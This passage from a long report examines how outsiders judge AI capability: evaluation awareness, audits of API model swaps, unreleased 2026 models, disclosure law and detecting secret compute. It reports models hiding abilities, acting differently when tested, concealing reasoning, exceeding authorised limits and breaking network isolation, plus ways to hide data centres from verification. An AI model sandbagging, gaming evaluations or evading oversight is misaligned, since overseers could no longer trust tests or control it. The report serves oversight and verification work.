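Several of these methods depend on the model not knowing what the tester is doing. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model can recognize a test without inside knowledge, because benchmark questions are often tidier than real requests and their format may be familiar from the training text.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange seemed meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. They scored each transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test.

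The researchers then calculated the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. In each of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic families, the newest model did best.

These figures come from asking the models directly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, but this assumes the model answers honestly. A model hiding its abilities might also hide that it recognised the test, and nobody has yet found a good way to rule this out. The real conversations came from public sources, which may not resemble a company's ordinary traffic.

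Some models say, without being asked, that they might be being tested. *EvalDetectBench* cites Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also notice a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the activations of each of the six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

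A model can also recognise a test without acting differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. In another experiment, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved as it did with real users. This adjustment could be a useful check for a tester with access to the model's internals.

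A tester often can't tell whether a model's recognition of the test affected the result. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding an ability in chemistry, and you compare its scores with and without a high-stakes warning. If this comparison catches 80% of models that are hiding an ability and wrongly flags 10% of those that aren't, a pass lowers the chance that the model is hiding one from 10% to about 2.4%.

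Now suppose that 80% of the models that hide ability recognise both versions as tests and do equally badly in each. The comparison can catch only some of the remaining 20%. After a clean result, the chance that the model is hiding ability is still about 9.4%, so you have learned almost nothing. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a clean result is weaker evidence when a model is good at recognising tests.

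Evaluation awareness casts less doubt on a high score than on a low one, because a model usually can't solve a problem just by knowing it is being tested. The exception is cheating, for example if the model recognises the benchmark and looks up the answers.

Testers can make their tests look more like real work. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend reporting, alongside a test's results, how easily it can be recognised as a test. These steps may sometimes not be enough. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

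## Judging what a developer has built but not released

Outsiders can't run any of these tests on a model that a company keeps in-house. They have to start with the company's public models, then look for people or documents that describe the unreleased ones.

### What a public service is running

A customer who pays for a named model gets back only text and has to trust that the named model wrote it. *KBF* (2026), which is about services that resell access to other companies' models, points out that budget models cost much less than flagship ones, so a reseller can profit by secretly substituting a budget model for a flagship. An honest provider may also compress a model to save money, which can change its answers slightly.

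One answer can't settle the matter, because an LLM chooses its words partly at random, but many answers to the same prompts can. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test. The tester collects answers from a trusted copy of the model (A) and from the service (B), then asks whether both sets could have come from the same source. The test uses a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

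MMD² = (average similarity within A) + (average similarity within B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The trusted copy answers "blue" 80% of the time and "green" 20% of the time, while the service gives each answer half the time. The probability of a match is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 for two answers from the trusted copy, 0.50 for two from the service, and 0.50 for one from each. The result is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. The result would be 0 if the service gave each answer as often as the trusted copy does.

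With a limited number of answers, even identical services will differ somewhat by chance. To check for this, the tester can pool the answers, divide them at random into two new sets, recalculate the difference, and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 50 of the random divisions produce a difference as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Long answers almost never match exactly, so the researchers also counted how many characters matched position by position. With an average of ten answers per prompt, this kind of test typically had about a 77% chance of detecting an altered model. The researchers then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had released. The test detects a difference but not the reason for it, so these results don't establish that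 the eleven companies were cheating.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the tester typically generates 100 answers on their own copy of the model and ranks the service's answer among them. If the service runs the same model, the ranks across prompts should be spread evenly. The tester needs the probabilities that the reference model gives to each word, which are easy to get from an open model such as Llama but usually impossible to get from a closed one.

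*KBF* can check resellers of closed models, because it compares the reseller with the developer's official service. It uses questions near the edge of what a model knows, where different models tend to fail on different things. It caught all 155 of the swaps it was tested on, across 16 services, and raised no false alarm in 16 honest comparisons. With only 16 comparisons, though, a test with a false-alarm rate of 17% would still raise no false alarm about one time in 20.

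A provider might also swap models for only some requests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the share of swapped requests from the returned text alone. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) report detecting a 10% share with a few hundred requests, at a cost of cents. Providers can try to evade detection, for example by mixing models at random or by recognising well-known benchmark questions and answering those with the advertised model.

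All of these tests need answers from both models they compare. They might show that a company's chatbot has changed since last month, but no test of the public service can reveal a model that the company never serves, because outsiders have no answers from it to compare.

Companies sometimes let people use an unreleased model under another name. In April 2024, a strong model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced GPT-4o and confirmed that it had been testing a version there under a similar name. In April 2025, "Quasar Alpha" appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and within two weeks OpenAI identified it as an early version of GPT-4.1. These delays were short because OpenAI was doing its last tests before each launch.

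### Unreleased models that came to light in 2026

The best-documented cases of 2026 reached the public in quite different ways.

| Unreleased model | How outsiders learned of it | How long after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Leaked drafts, March | After training had finished, and about two and a half months before a comparable model went on general release |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | OpenAI described it in July | Unknown |
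| OpenAI's mathematics model | OpenAI's claims in September, then 722 manuscripts on 6 October | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Press report on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved it | Shortly before its planned October release |
| Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 | An outside evaluator's report on 5 November | Three to four months after training for Model 2, two months at most for Model 4 |

The public learned about Anthropic's Mythos model through an accidental leak. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), a default setting in the company's content management system had made nearly 3,000 internal documents public. They included draft announcements that Anthropic had finished training a model "larger and more intelligent" than its Opus line. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing the model with selected customers and called it the most capable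 it had built.

In April, Anthropic gave roughly 50 partners access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing, saying the model's hacking ability made it too dangerous for general release. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* asks whether the warnings were partly marketing, or a cover for not having enough computing power to serve everyone. The leaked drafts do say that the model was very expensive to run. The danger and the computing shortage could both be real, and neither casts doubt on the gap between what Anthropic had built and what it had released.

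The evidence about the mathematics model is better, because mathematicians can check a proof without access to the system that produced it. OpenAI published many of the 722 manuscripts with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, but warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. An Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, later used a research version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities said they had formally verified it.

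A correct proof sets a lower bound on what a model and its users can do together. It doesn't show how much of the work the mathematician did, how many attempts failed, or whether the model is unusually good at anything else. Outsiders have OpenAI's own description of the long-horizon model (one built for long tasks with many steps), but that is weaker evidence than a result they could check.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. In a document dated 18 November, the company said it had delayed the model to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. By then OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, for professional use, so the shelved model was probably no longer much more capable than the company's released models.

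An incident can also expose an unreleased model. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked its systems, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes the models involved as unreleased.

Small traces can also reveal an unreleased model, but they are easy to misread. Kiến Thức's *Lộ diện dấu vết hai mô hình AI mới* describes screenshots in which "gpt-6.2-astra" appeared in some users' usage statistics between 26 October and 1 November, although the menu offered only GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI confirmed that trace by releasing the model on 17 November. A hidden "Mythos 5.5" label in the code of Anthropic's website vanished within a day. Someone uploaded a fake checkpoint of the next Mythos to Hugging Face, which others exposed when they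 found they could regenerate its numbers from the file names. Even a real label is evidence only that someone wrote a name, so it can't be used to judge how good the model is.

The table can't include models that are still hidden, so typical delays may be longer than it shows.

### Estimating how far ahead an internal model is

Epoch AI's index of benchmark results gives a rough way to turn a delay into a difference in ability. The best score on it has been rising by about 14 to 15 points a year. If that rate also holds inside a company,

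lead in points = points per year × months ahead / 12

By this estimate, a model four months ahead of the public one would score 4.7 to 5 points higher. GPT-5.2 scores about 4 points more than GPT-5, so the hidden model would be a real improvement but not a fundamentally different system.

The length of the tasks a model can handle gives another estimate. Researchers measure it by how long the tasks take a skilled person, and recent estimates have it doubling about every four months:

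ratio of task lengths = 2^(months ahead / doubling time in months)

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a model four months ahead could handle tasks twice as long, for example eight hours of a person's work instead of four. With a doubling time of three months, the tasks would be about 2.5 times as long, and with seven months, about 1.5 times.

The number of months in these formulas should be the time between the completion of the public model and the completion of the internal one, because a model doesn't improve while it awaits release. Suppose that a company finishes one model in January and sells it from February, then finishes another in June and holds it until October. The internal model is five months ahead in both July and September. Capability also rises in jumps as new models arrive, so the lead can be much larger or smaller than the average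 trend implies.

The trend may have sped up. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment used AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If Epoch's trend sped up by the same factor, a four-month lead would amount to about 9 points, with a range of 7 to 14 across the interval. But when METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4, which gives about 7 points.

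Someone who looked only at released models could have missed this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that the public models alone fit a pattern of steady progress with one jump at Mythos, but that the internal models rule this out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a factor of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic hadn't released.

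METR's work also allows a rough check on the method. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, gives AECI scores of 178.6 for the unreleased Model 4, and 174.5 and 172.5 for the public models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Model 4 was therefore 4.1 points ahead of the better public model. That lead equals a little over three months of progress at 14 to 15 points a year, and less than two months at 1.9 times that rate. Model 4 finished training in September or October, and Opus 5.5 went on sale on 22 September, so a lead of a few months is plausible. However, the two indexes may not use the same units, and the last few points may represent larger or smaller gains in capability than earlier ones.

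Both formulas also assume that the internal model is better at every task. A model trained heavily on mathematics could be years ahead of the public one in number theory and no better at planning a holiday. A company can also give its staff tools, computing time and looser safeguards that customers don't get, so the difference between what staff and customers can do with the models may be larger than the difference between the models.

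### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Developers usually publish a system card, a technical report on a model, when they release the model, so it helps show in retrospect how strong the model was while it was hidden. Anthropic's risk reports are more relevant to judging unreleased models because they also consider models that the company uses internally.

The public version of a risk report can be less informative than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic added that the overall factor might plausibly have exceeded 2, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from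 the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was true, but most readers would have imagined a lower figure.

A company can be right about its models and still give poor reasons. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR (2026) also reviewed the February report and found that its argument didn't adequately support the conclusion, partly because the argument relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions.

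Outside evaluators are currently the best source, because they can see data that the public can't and have less reason to flatter the company. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and saw benchmark scores, records of computing use and results from unreleased models. METR takes no payment for such work, though its *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies have provided access and free use of their models.

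In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the employees had answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. It estimated a speedup of about 2 times for the whole company and said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

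Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that this had happened and which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. This is better than silent cuts because readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they still can't check the argument. When reading any outside review, it helps to know who chose what the evaluators saw, who could delete what they wrote, and whether the evaluators could disclose the deletions.

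A visiting evaluator also sees the company only for a limited time. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's commitment to do so. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR's assessment was separate from this commitment and had begun well before it. An embedded evaluator could notice a new training run when it starts instead of hearing about it months later, but would still depend on the company for access. Nobody outside the companies has yet seen enough of the arrangement to judge how well it works.

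Employees can reveal what their company would prefer to keep quiet. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some of these models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. The number of sources strengthens the claim, and the company responses quoted by Mills don't dispute the gap. But the sources are anonymous, some may have been repeating the same office talk, and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. On Anthropic's index, Model 4 led the best public model by 4.1 points. People who use a model every day may notice strengths that an index misses, or they may judge it by its best moments.

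*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives internal figures on how well the company's models predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token (word or piece of a word) that came next, so lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the models typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%.

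Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures show a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to its next internal model. The figures are therefore direct evidence from the company that its internal model is ahead of its released ones. It is difficult to infer how much more capable the internal model is, because the measure covers only the first stage of training. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on it but are 28 points apart on Epoch's index.

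A prospectus is another company document worth reading. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Anthropic's prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors. Companies can be liable for misleading investors, so they have a strong reason not to make false statements in a prospectus. But liability also encourages them to list every danger they can think of, and you can't learn from a general warning what a particular model can do.

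### What the law requires

As of December 2026, none of the laws below requires a company to tell the public that it has a stronger model in-house.

| Law | Who it covers | In force | Models used only internally |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with further duties above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | Large developers must explain how they manage the risks and send summaries of their assessments to the state |
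| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, with thresholds close to California's | 1 January 2027 | Largely modelled on California's rules |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Most duties depend on placing the model on the market |

California's law addresses internal use most directly. A large developer must publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

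The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. It also requires a public report on each new frontier model, but only when the developer makes the model available to others. A company could therefore send the state its summaries, comply fully with the law, and use a much stronger model internally for a year without its customers knowing. It could not lawfully make materially false statements about catastrophic risks from the model, but it could stay silent about the model's capabilities.

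California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's limit is 72 hours. These reports may reveal more than scheduled ones because a company can't time them around a product launch, but they go to officials first.

Illinois legislators also considered frontier AI bills in 2026. Anyone relying on Illinois law should check which provisions have passed and when they take effect.

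The EU's AI Act doesn't cover research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Its recitals, which guide how courts read it, also suggest that a model used only for internal processes may not count as on the market, provided that those processes aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. A company that uses a hidden model to write code for its next model might argue that the Act doesn't cover the hidden one. Signatories to the voluntary code of practice for these models agree to go further and assess risks throughout a model's life.

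Whistleblower protection also has gaps. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a substantial danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer on another team must rely on more general employment law, and SB 53 doesn't cover disclosures to journalists. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

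All these laws also depend on thresholds that a company calculates for itself. A developer that trains a strong model with less computing power, or has less revenue, might have to give the state much less information.

### Whether developers should say what they have

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a product before it goes on sale, as with crash tests for cars or choking-hazard checks for toys, doesn't suit AI. Such tests are usually meant to protect customers, but an AI model can do harm before its release. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or it could do damage by itself. The attack on Hugging Face has since shown that an unreleased model can do damage by itself.

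Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes the fullest case for supervising developers' internal use of AI. Apollo, a research organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, expects the most advanced systems to work first inside the companies that develop them. It particularly worries that a company might let AI systems do more and more of the research on their successors until it could no longer control them, or might gain enormous power from a lead that nobody else could see. Apollo recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal use, restrict who and what can use the strongest models, and share information about them with selected outsiders, including governments.

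None of this requires a company to publish everything. McCandlish defended Anthropic's cuts to METR's report, arguing that the evidence was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. There is a similar argument for restricting a model that is good at hacking. If software companies can use it for a few months before everyone else, they have time to find and fix some of the weaknesses in their software.

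These are good reasons to keep methods secret and restrict access, but much weaker reasons to hide that a model exists or how it scores. A rival who learns that Model 4 scored 178.6 learns that such a score is possible, but not how to achieve it. Still, news of a large lead can speed up a race. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer view of its position, but published them anyway because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

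Keeping a model in-house isn't a safety measure by itself. Some employees Mills spoke to favoured reserving the strongest models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The Hong Kong site unwire.hk, in *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an internal research model, which no customer had ever used, broke through its network isolation.

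Restricted access also determines who benefits. The partners in Project Glasswing included Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and Big Technology asks what happens when a few companies that already dominate their industries get the best models first. A small hospital's software has weaknesses too, and the hospital may have to wait for one of the partners to repair them.

A reasonable compromise would be for each developer to publish, every few months, its strongest internal model's scores on a few agreed tests, the month training finished, and whether an outside evaluator has confirmed both. Outsiders could then calculate the lead instead of guessing it from leaks. Agreeing on the tests would be hard. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists the problems Pachocki sees with his own proposal. The first is that developers use different evaluation data and train on different mixtures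 of text, so one company's figure of 0.76 can't yet be compared with another's.

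## Whether a whole project could stay secret

A boast, a leak or an incident can reveal a known developer's unreleased model. A stronger claim is that some government or company already has a far more capable system, built by a project that nobody outside knows exists. Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* suggests that a military command centre under construction near Beijing may also conceal a data centre for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He says that he knows of no public evidence of large computing facilities there, but that a government running such a programme would try to hide the evidence.

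That is true, but it could be said in defence of any secret project, real or imaginary. Silence is stronger evidence against a project if outsiders would probably have noticed it. Suppose you start with a 5% chance that a project exists. If outsiders would have spotted it nine times out of ten and haven't, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If they would have spotted it only two times in ten, it falls only to about 4%. Testing such a claim therefore means working out what the project would need and who would see it.

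| Need | Trace | What can weaken the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, customs data, stock that goes missing | Smuggling, or using chips that a known company already owns |
| Power | Substations, grid contracts, fuel deliveries | Private generators, or a site that already uses a lot of power |
| Buildings | Cleared land, cooling equipment, permits | Mines and ordinary industrial buildings |
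| Staff | Leaks, spies, researchers who stop publishing | A small team, or AI systems doing the research |
| Money | Loans, budgets, suppliers' accounts | Classified budgets and shell companies |
| Data | Heavy copying of websites, licences, hired experts | Public collections that anyone can download |

Data is the weakest clue to a secret project, because the project can download a large public collection of web pages without attracting attention. Chips, power and buildings are better clues to a large project, because it needs more of all three as it does more computing.

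### The footprint of one large training run

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and lists it as the largest known training run. Four assumptions turn this into a number of chips and an amount of power:

- Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.
- The chips average 40% of that speed, because they spend time waiting for data and for one another.
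- The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds.
- Each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and network but not the cooling.

chips = 5 × 10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 145,000

power = 145,000 × 1.4 kW ≈ 203 megawatts (MW)

Cooling and power conversion might add a fifth, for a total of about 240 MW.

This calculation describes an imaginary project, not what xAI did. Epoch AI estimates that the Grok 4 run took 246 million H100-hours, or about 102,500 chips running for 100 days. That is fewer chips than in the calculation because Epoch's figure implies that each chip averaged about 57% of 10¹⁵ operations per second. Epoch warns that xAI's public statements are often vague, so neither number is precise.

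Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of computing equipment at $38 billion per gigawatt, so a site of this size would cost about $7.7 billion. Renting the chips for the run would cost about $700 million, at the rate of roughly $2 per chip per hour that Epoch AI used for Grok 4. But the cloud company would know that someone had used at least 100,000 chips for three months.

Sites of this size already exist. The estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and *Google Omaha* (2026), which give computing capacity as the equivalent number of H100s.

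| Site | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Cost to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| The calculated run | 145,000 | 203 MW | $7.7 billion |
| VNET, Inner Mongolia | 123,000 | 221 MW | $8.4 billion |
| Huawei, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 170 MW | $6.4 billion |
| Google, Nebraska | 199,000 | 237 MW | $9.0 billion |

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the Huawei site has 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 must therefore have room for about eight of the calculated runs at once.

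A real project would need more computing than the calculation includes. Epoch AI finds that companies use many times as much computing on experiments and dead ends as on the final training run. Grok 4 also dates from 2025, and the computing used for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. A secret project would need several times 145,000 chips to get far ahead of the visible companies by scale alone.

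### Finding a data centre from outside

Data centres are easiest to recognise by their cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that goes into the chips comes out as heat. Epoch also looks for rows of backup generators and a substation. Free, low-resolution satellite images show when builders clear the land and put on roofs. Commercial images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better show the individual fans, and Epoch then estimates

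power for computing = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so if it estimates 200 MW, the true value would usually be between about 143 and 280 MW. The error can be much larger if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and first calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

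But these are errors in measuring sites that somebody has already found. Epoch usually starts from an announcement, a news story or an existing database, and uses images to confirm the location. In December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. So a site's absence from the database is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

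Permits and power records can supply some of the missing information. Developers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application may give their number and size. Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building an AI data center in your town* advises residents to search for names like "technology campus" too, and to pay more attention to a planned substation or a large power request than to the project's name. These records help only where governments publish them.

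*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a site can get before each detection method fails. Its figure for satellites comes from an image classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. A 10 MW site holds roughly 10,000 H100s in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers would stand out on a building that size, since only 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have them, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 100 kW, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container.

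The calculated run would draw 20 times that 10 MW threshold, so a site for it should be visible if nobody disguises it. But the threshold rests on one study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. Searching a whole country would also produce false alarms. If software wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a country with ten million large buildings would have 10,000 false alarms to check. Power records could narrow these down, though some cryptocurrency mines also draw hundreds of megawatts around the clock.

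### Following the chips

Searching for chips avoids the problem of disguised buildings. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for almost seven of the calculated runs, so tracing chips limits the size of a secret project but would still allow a large one.

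Large numbers of chips have already moved in secret. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations covered nearly 300,000. The estimate depends heavily on what share of smuggling becomes public, which Epoch put at 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. This only weakly supports Epoch's estimate, because Epoch borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

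Even the low end of Epoch's range would be enough for two of the calculated runs. But reporters found mostly small dealers selling dozens or hundreds of chips at a time to many buyers, and a single project would have to collect far more than that without anyone noticing. Large purchases attract attention. A $120 million order for about 2,400 chips was big enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia. In another case, Nvidia counted about 86,000 chips at the sites of a cloud company that had imported at least 136,000.

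A Chinese project could avoid smuggling by using Chinese chips, but these are scarce because China makes too little of the fast memory they need. Epoch AI projects that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its chip output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A secret project would therefore have to take chips from Chinese companies that badly want them, and those companies might notice.

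### Hiding a site on purpose

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden facilities with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, though they think a site at the top of that range would be hard to hide.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, worked through an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. It would need about 75 to 100 sealed pods and 150 to 200 MW. They estimate how much it would warm the water as

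temperature rise = heat output / (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

Releasing 200 MW of heat into a current moving at 0.17 metres per second would warm the water by about 0.3 °C if the heat mixed through a flow 100 metres wide and 10 metres deep. That is within the sea's natural variation, so a satellite would probably miss it. An underwater microphone could pick up the transformers' hum, but only within about 5 to 20 kilometres, and ships and wind farms hum at the same pitch.

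Construction would be easier to detect than the finished site. Only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay suitable power cables, and outsiders can track them. Repairs would also bring ships back. Meta's training run for Llama-3.1-405B, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 145,000 chips would be interrupted about every 21 minutes. Teague and colleagues conclude that a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be a much better hiding place, because technicians and deliveries can come and go.

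Such a site would still need power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a government with naval reactors might run a site without drawing power from the grid. The site would still have to get rid of its heat, and few private companies could get such a reactor.

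### How the footprint could shrink

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing, but estimates of how quickly vary widely. If the computing needed fell by a factor of three each year, a run that needs 145,000 chips today would need about 48,000 after one year, 16,000 after two and 5,400 after three. Those 5,400 chips would draw about 7.5 MW, which is below the point where Clymer's classifier began to fail. Getting below 10 MW would take more than four years if the computing needed halved each year, and about 16 months if it fell by a factor of ten each year.

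Published methods help someone who wants to build a system as good as Grok 4 in secret. They help much less with building one far ahead of everybody else, because the visible companies can use the same methods on many more chips. A 10 MW site holds about 7,000 of the chips in the calculation. To match a rival that trains on a million chips for the same length of time, its owners would need a method about 140 times as efficient as the rival's. They could also train for longer, since 48,000 chips can do the calculated run in 300 days, but the rival would keep improving in the meantime.

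A project could also divide its computing among many sites. The calculated run would fit in 21 sites of just under 10 MW each. Training normally requires very fast connections between chips, but newer methods exchange much less data. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) says DiLoCo, a family of these methods, could in theory work with less than 100 megabits per second, thousands of times slower than the connections inside a modern data centre. Someone could also split the work among several rented cloud services to stay below each company's reporting threshold, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares to splitting up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks.

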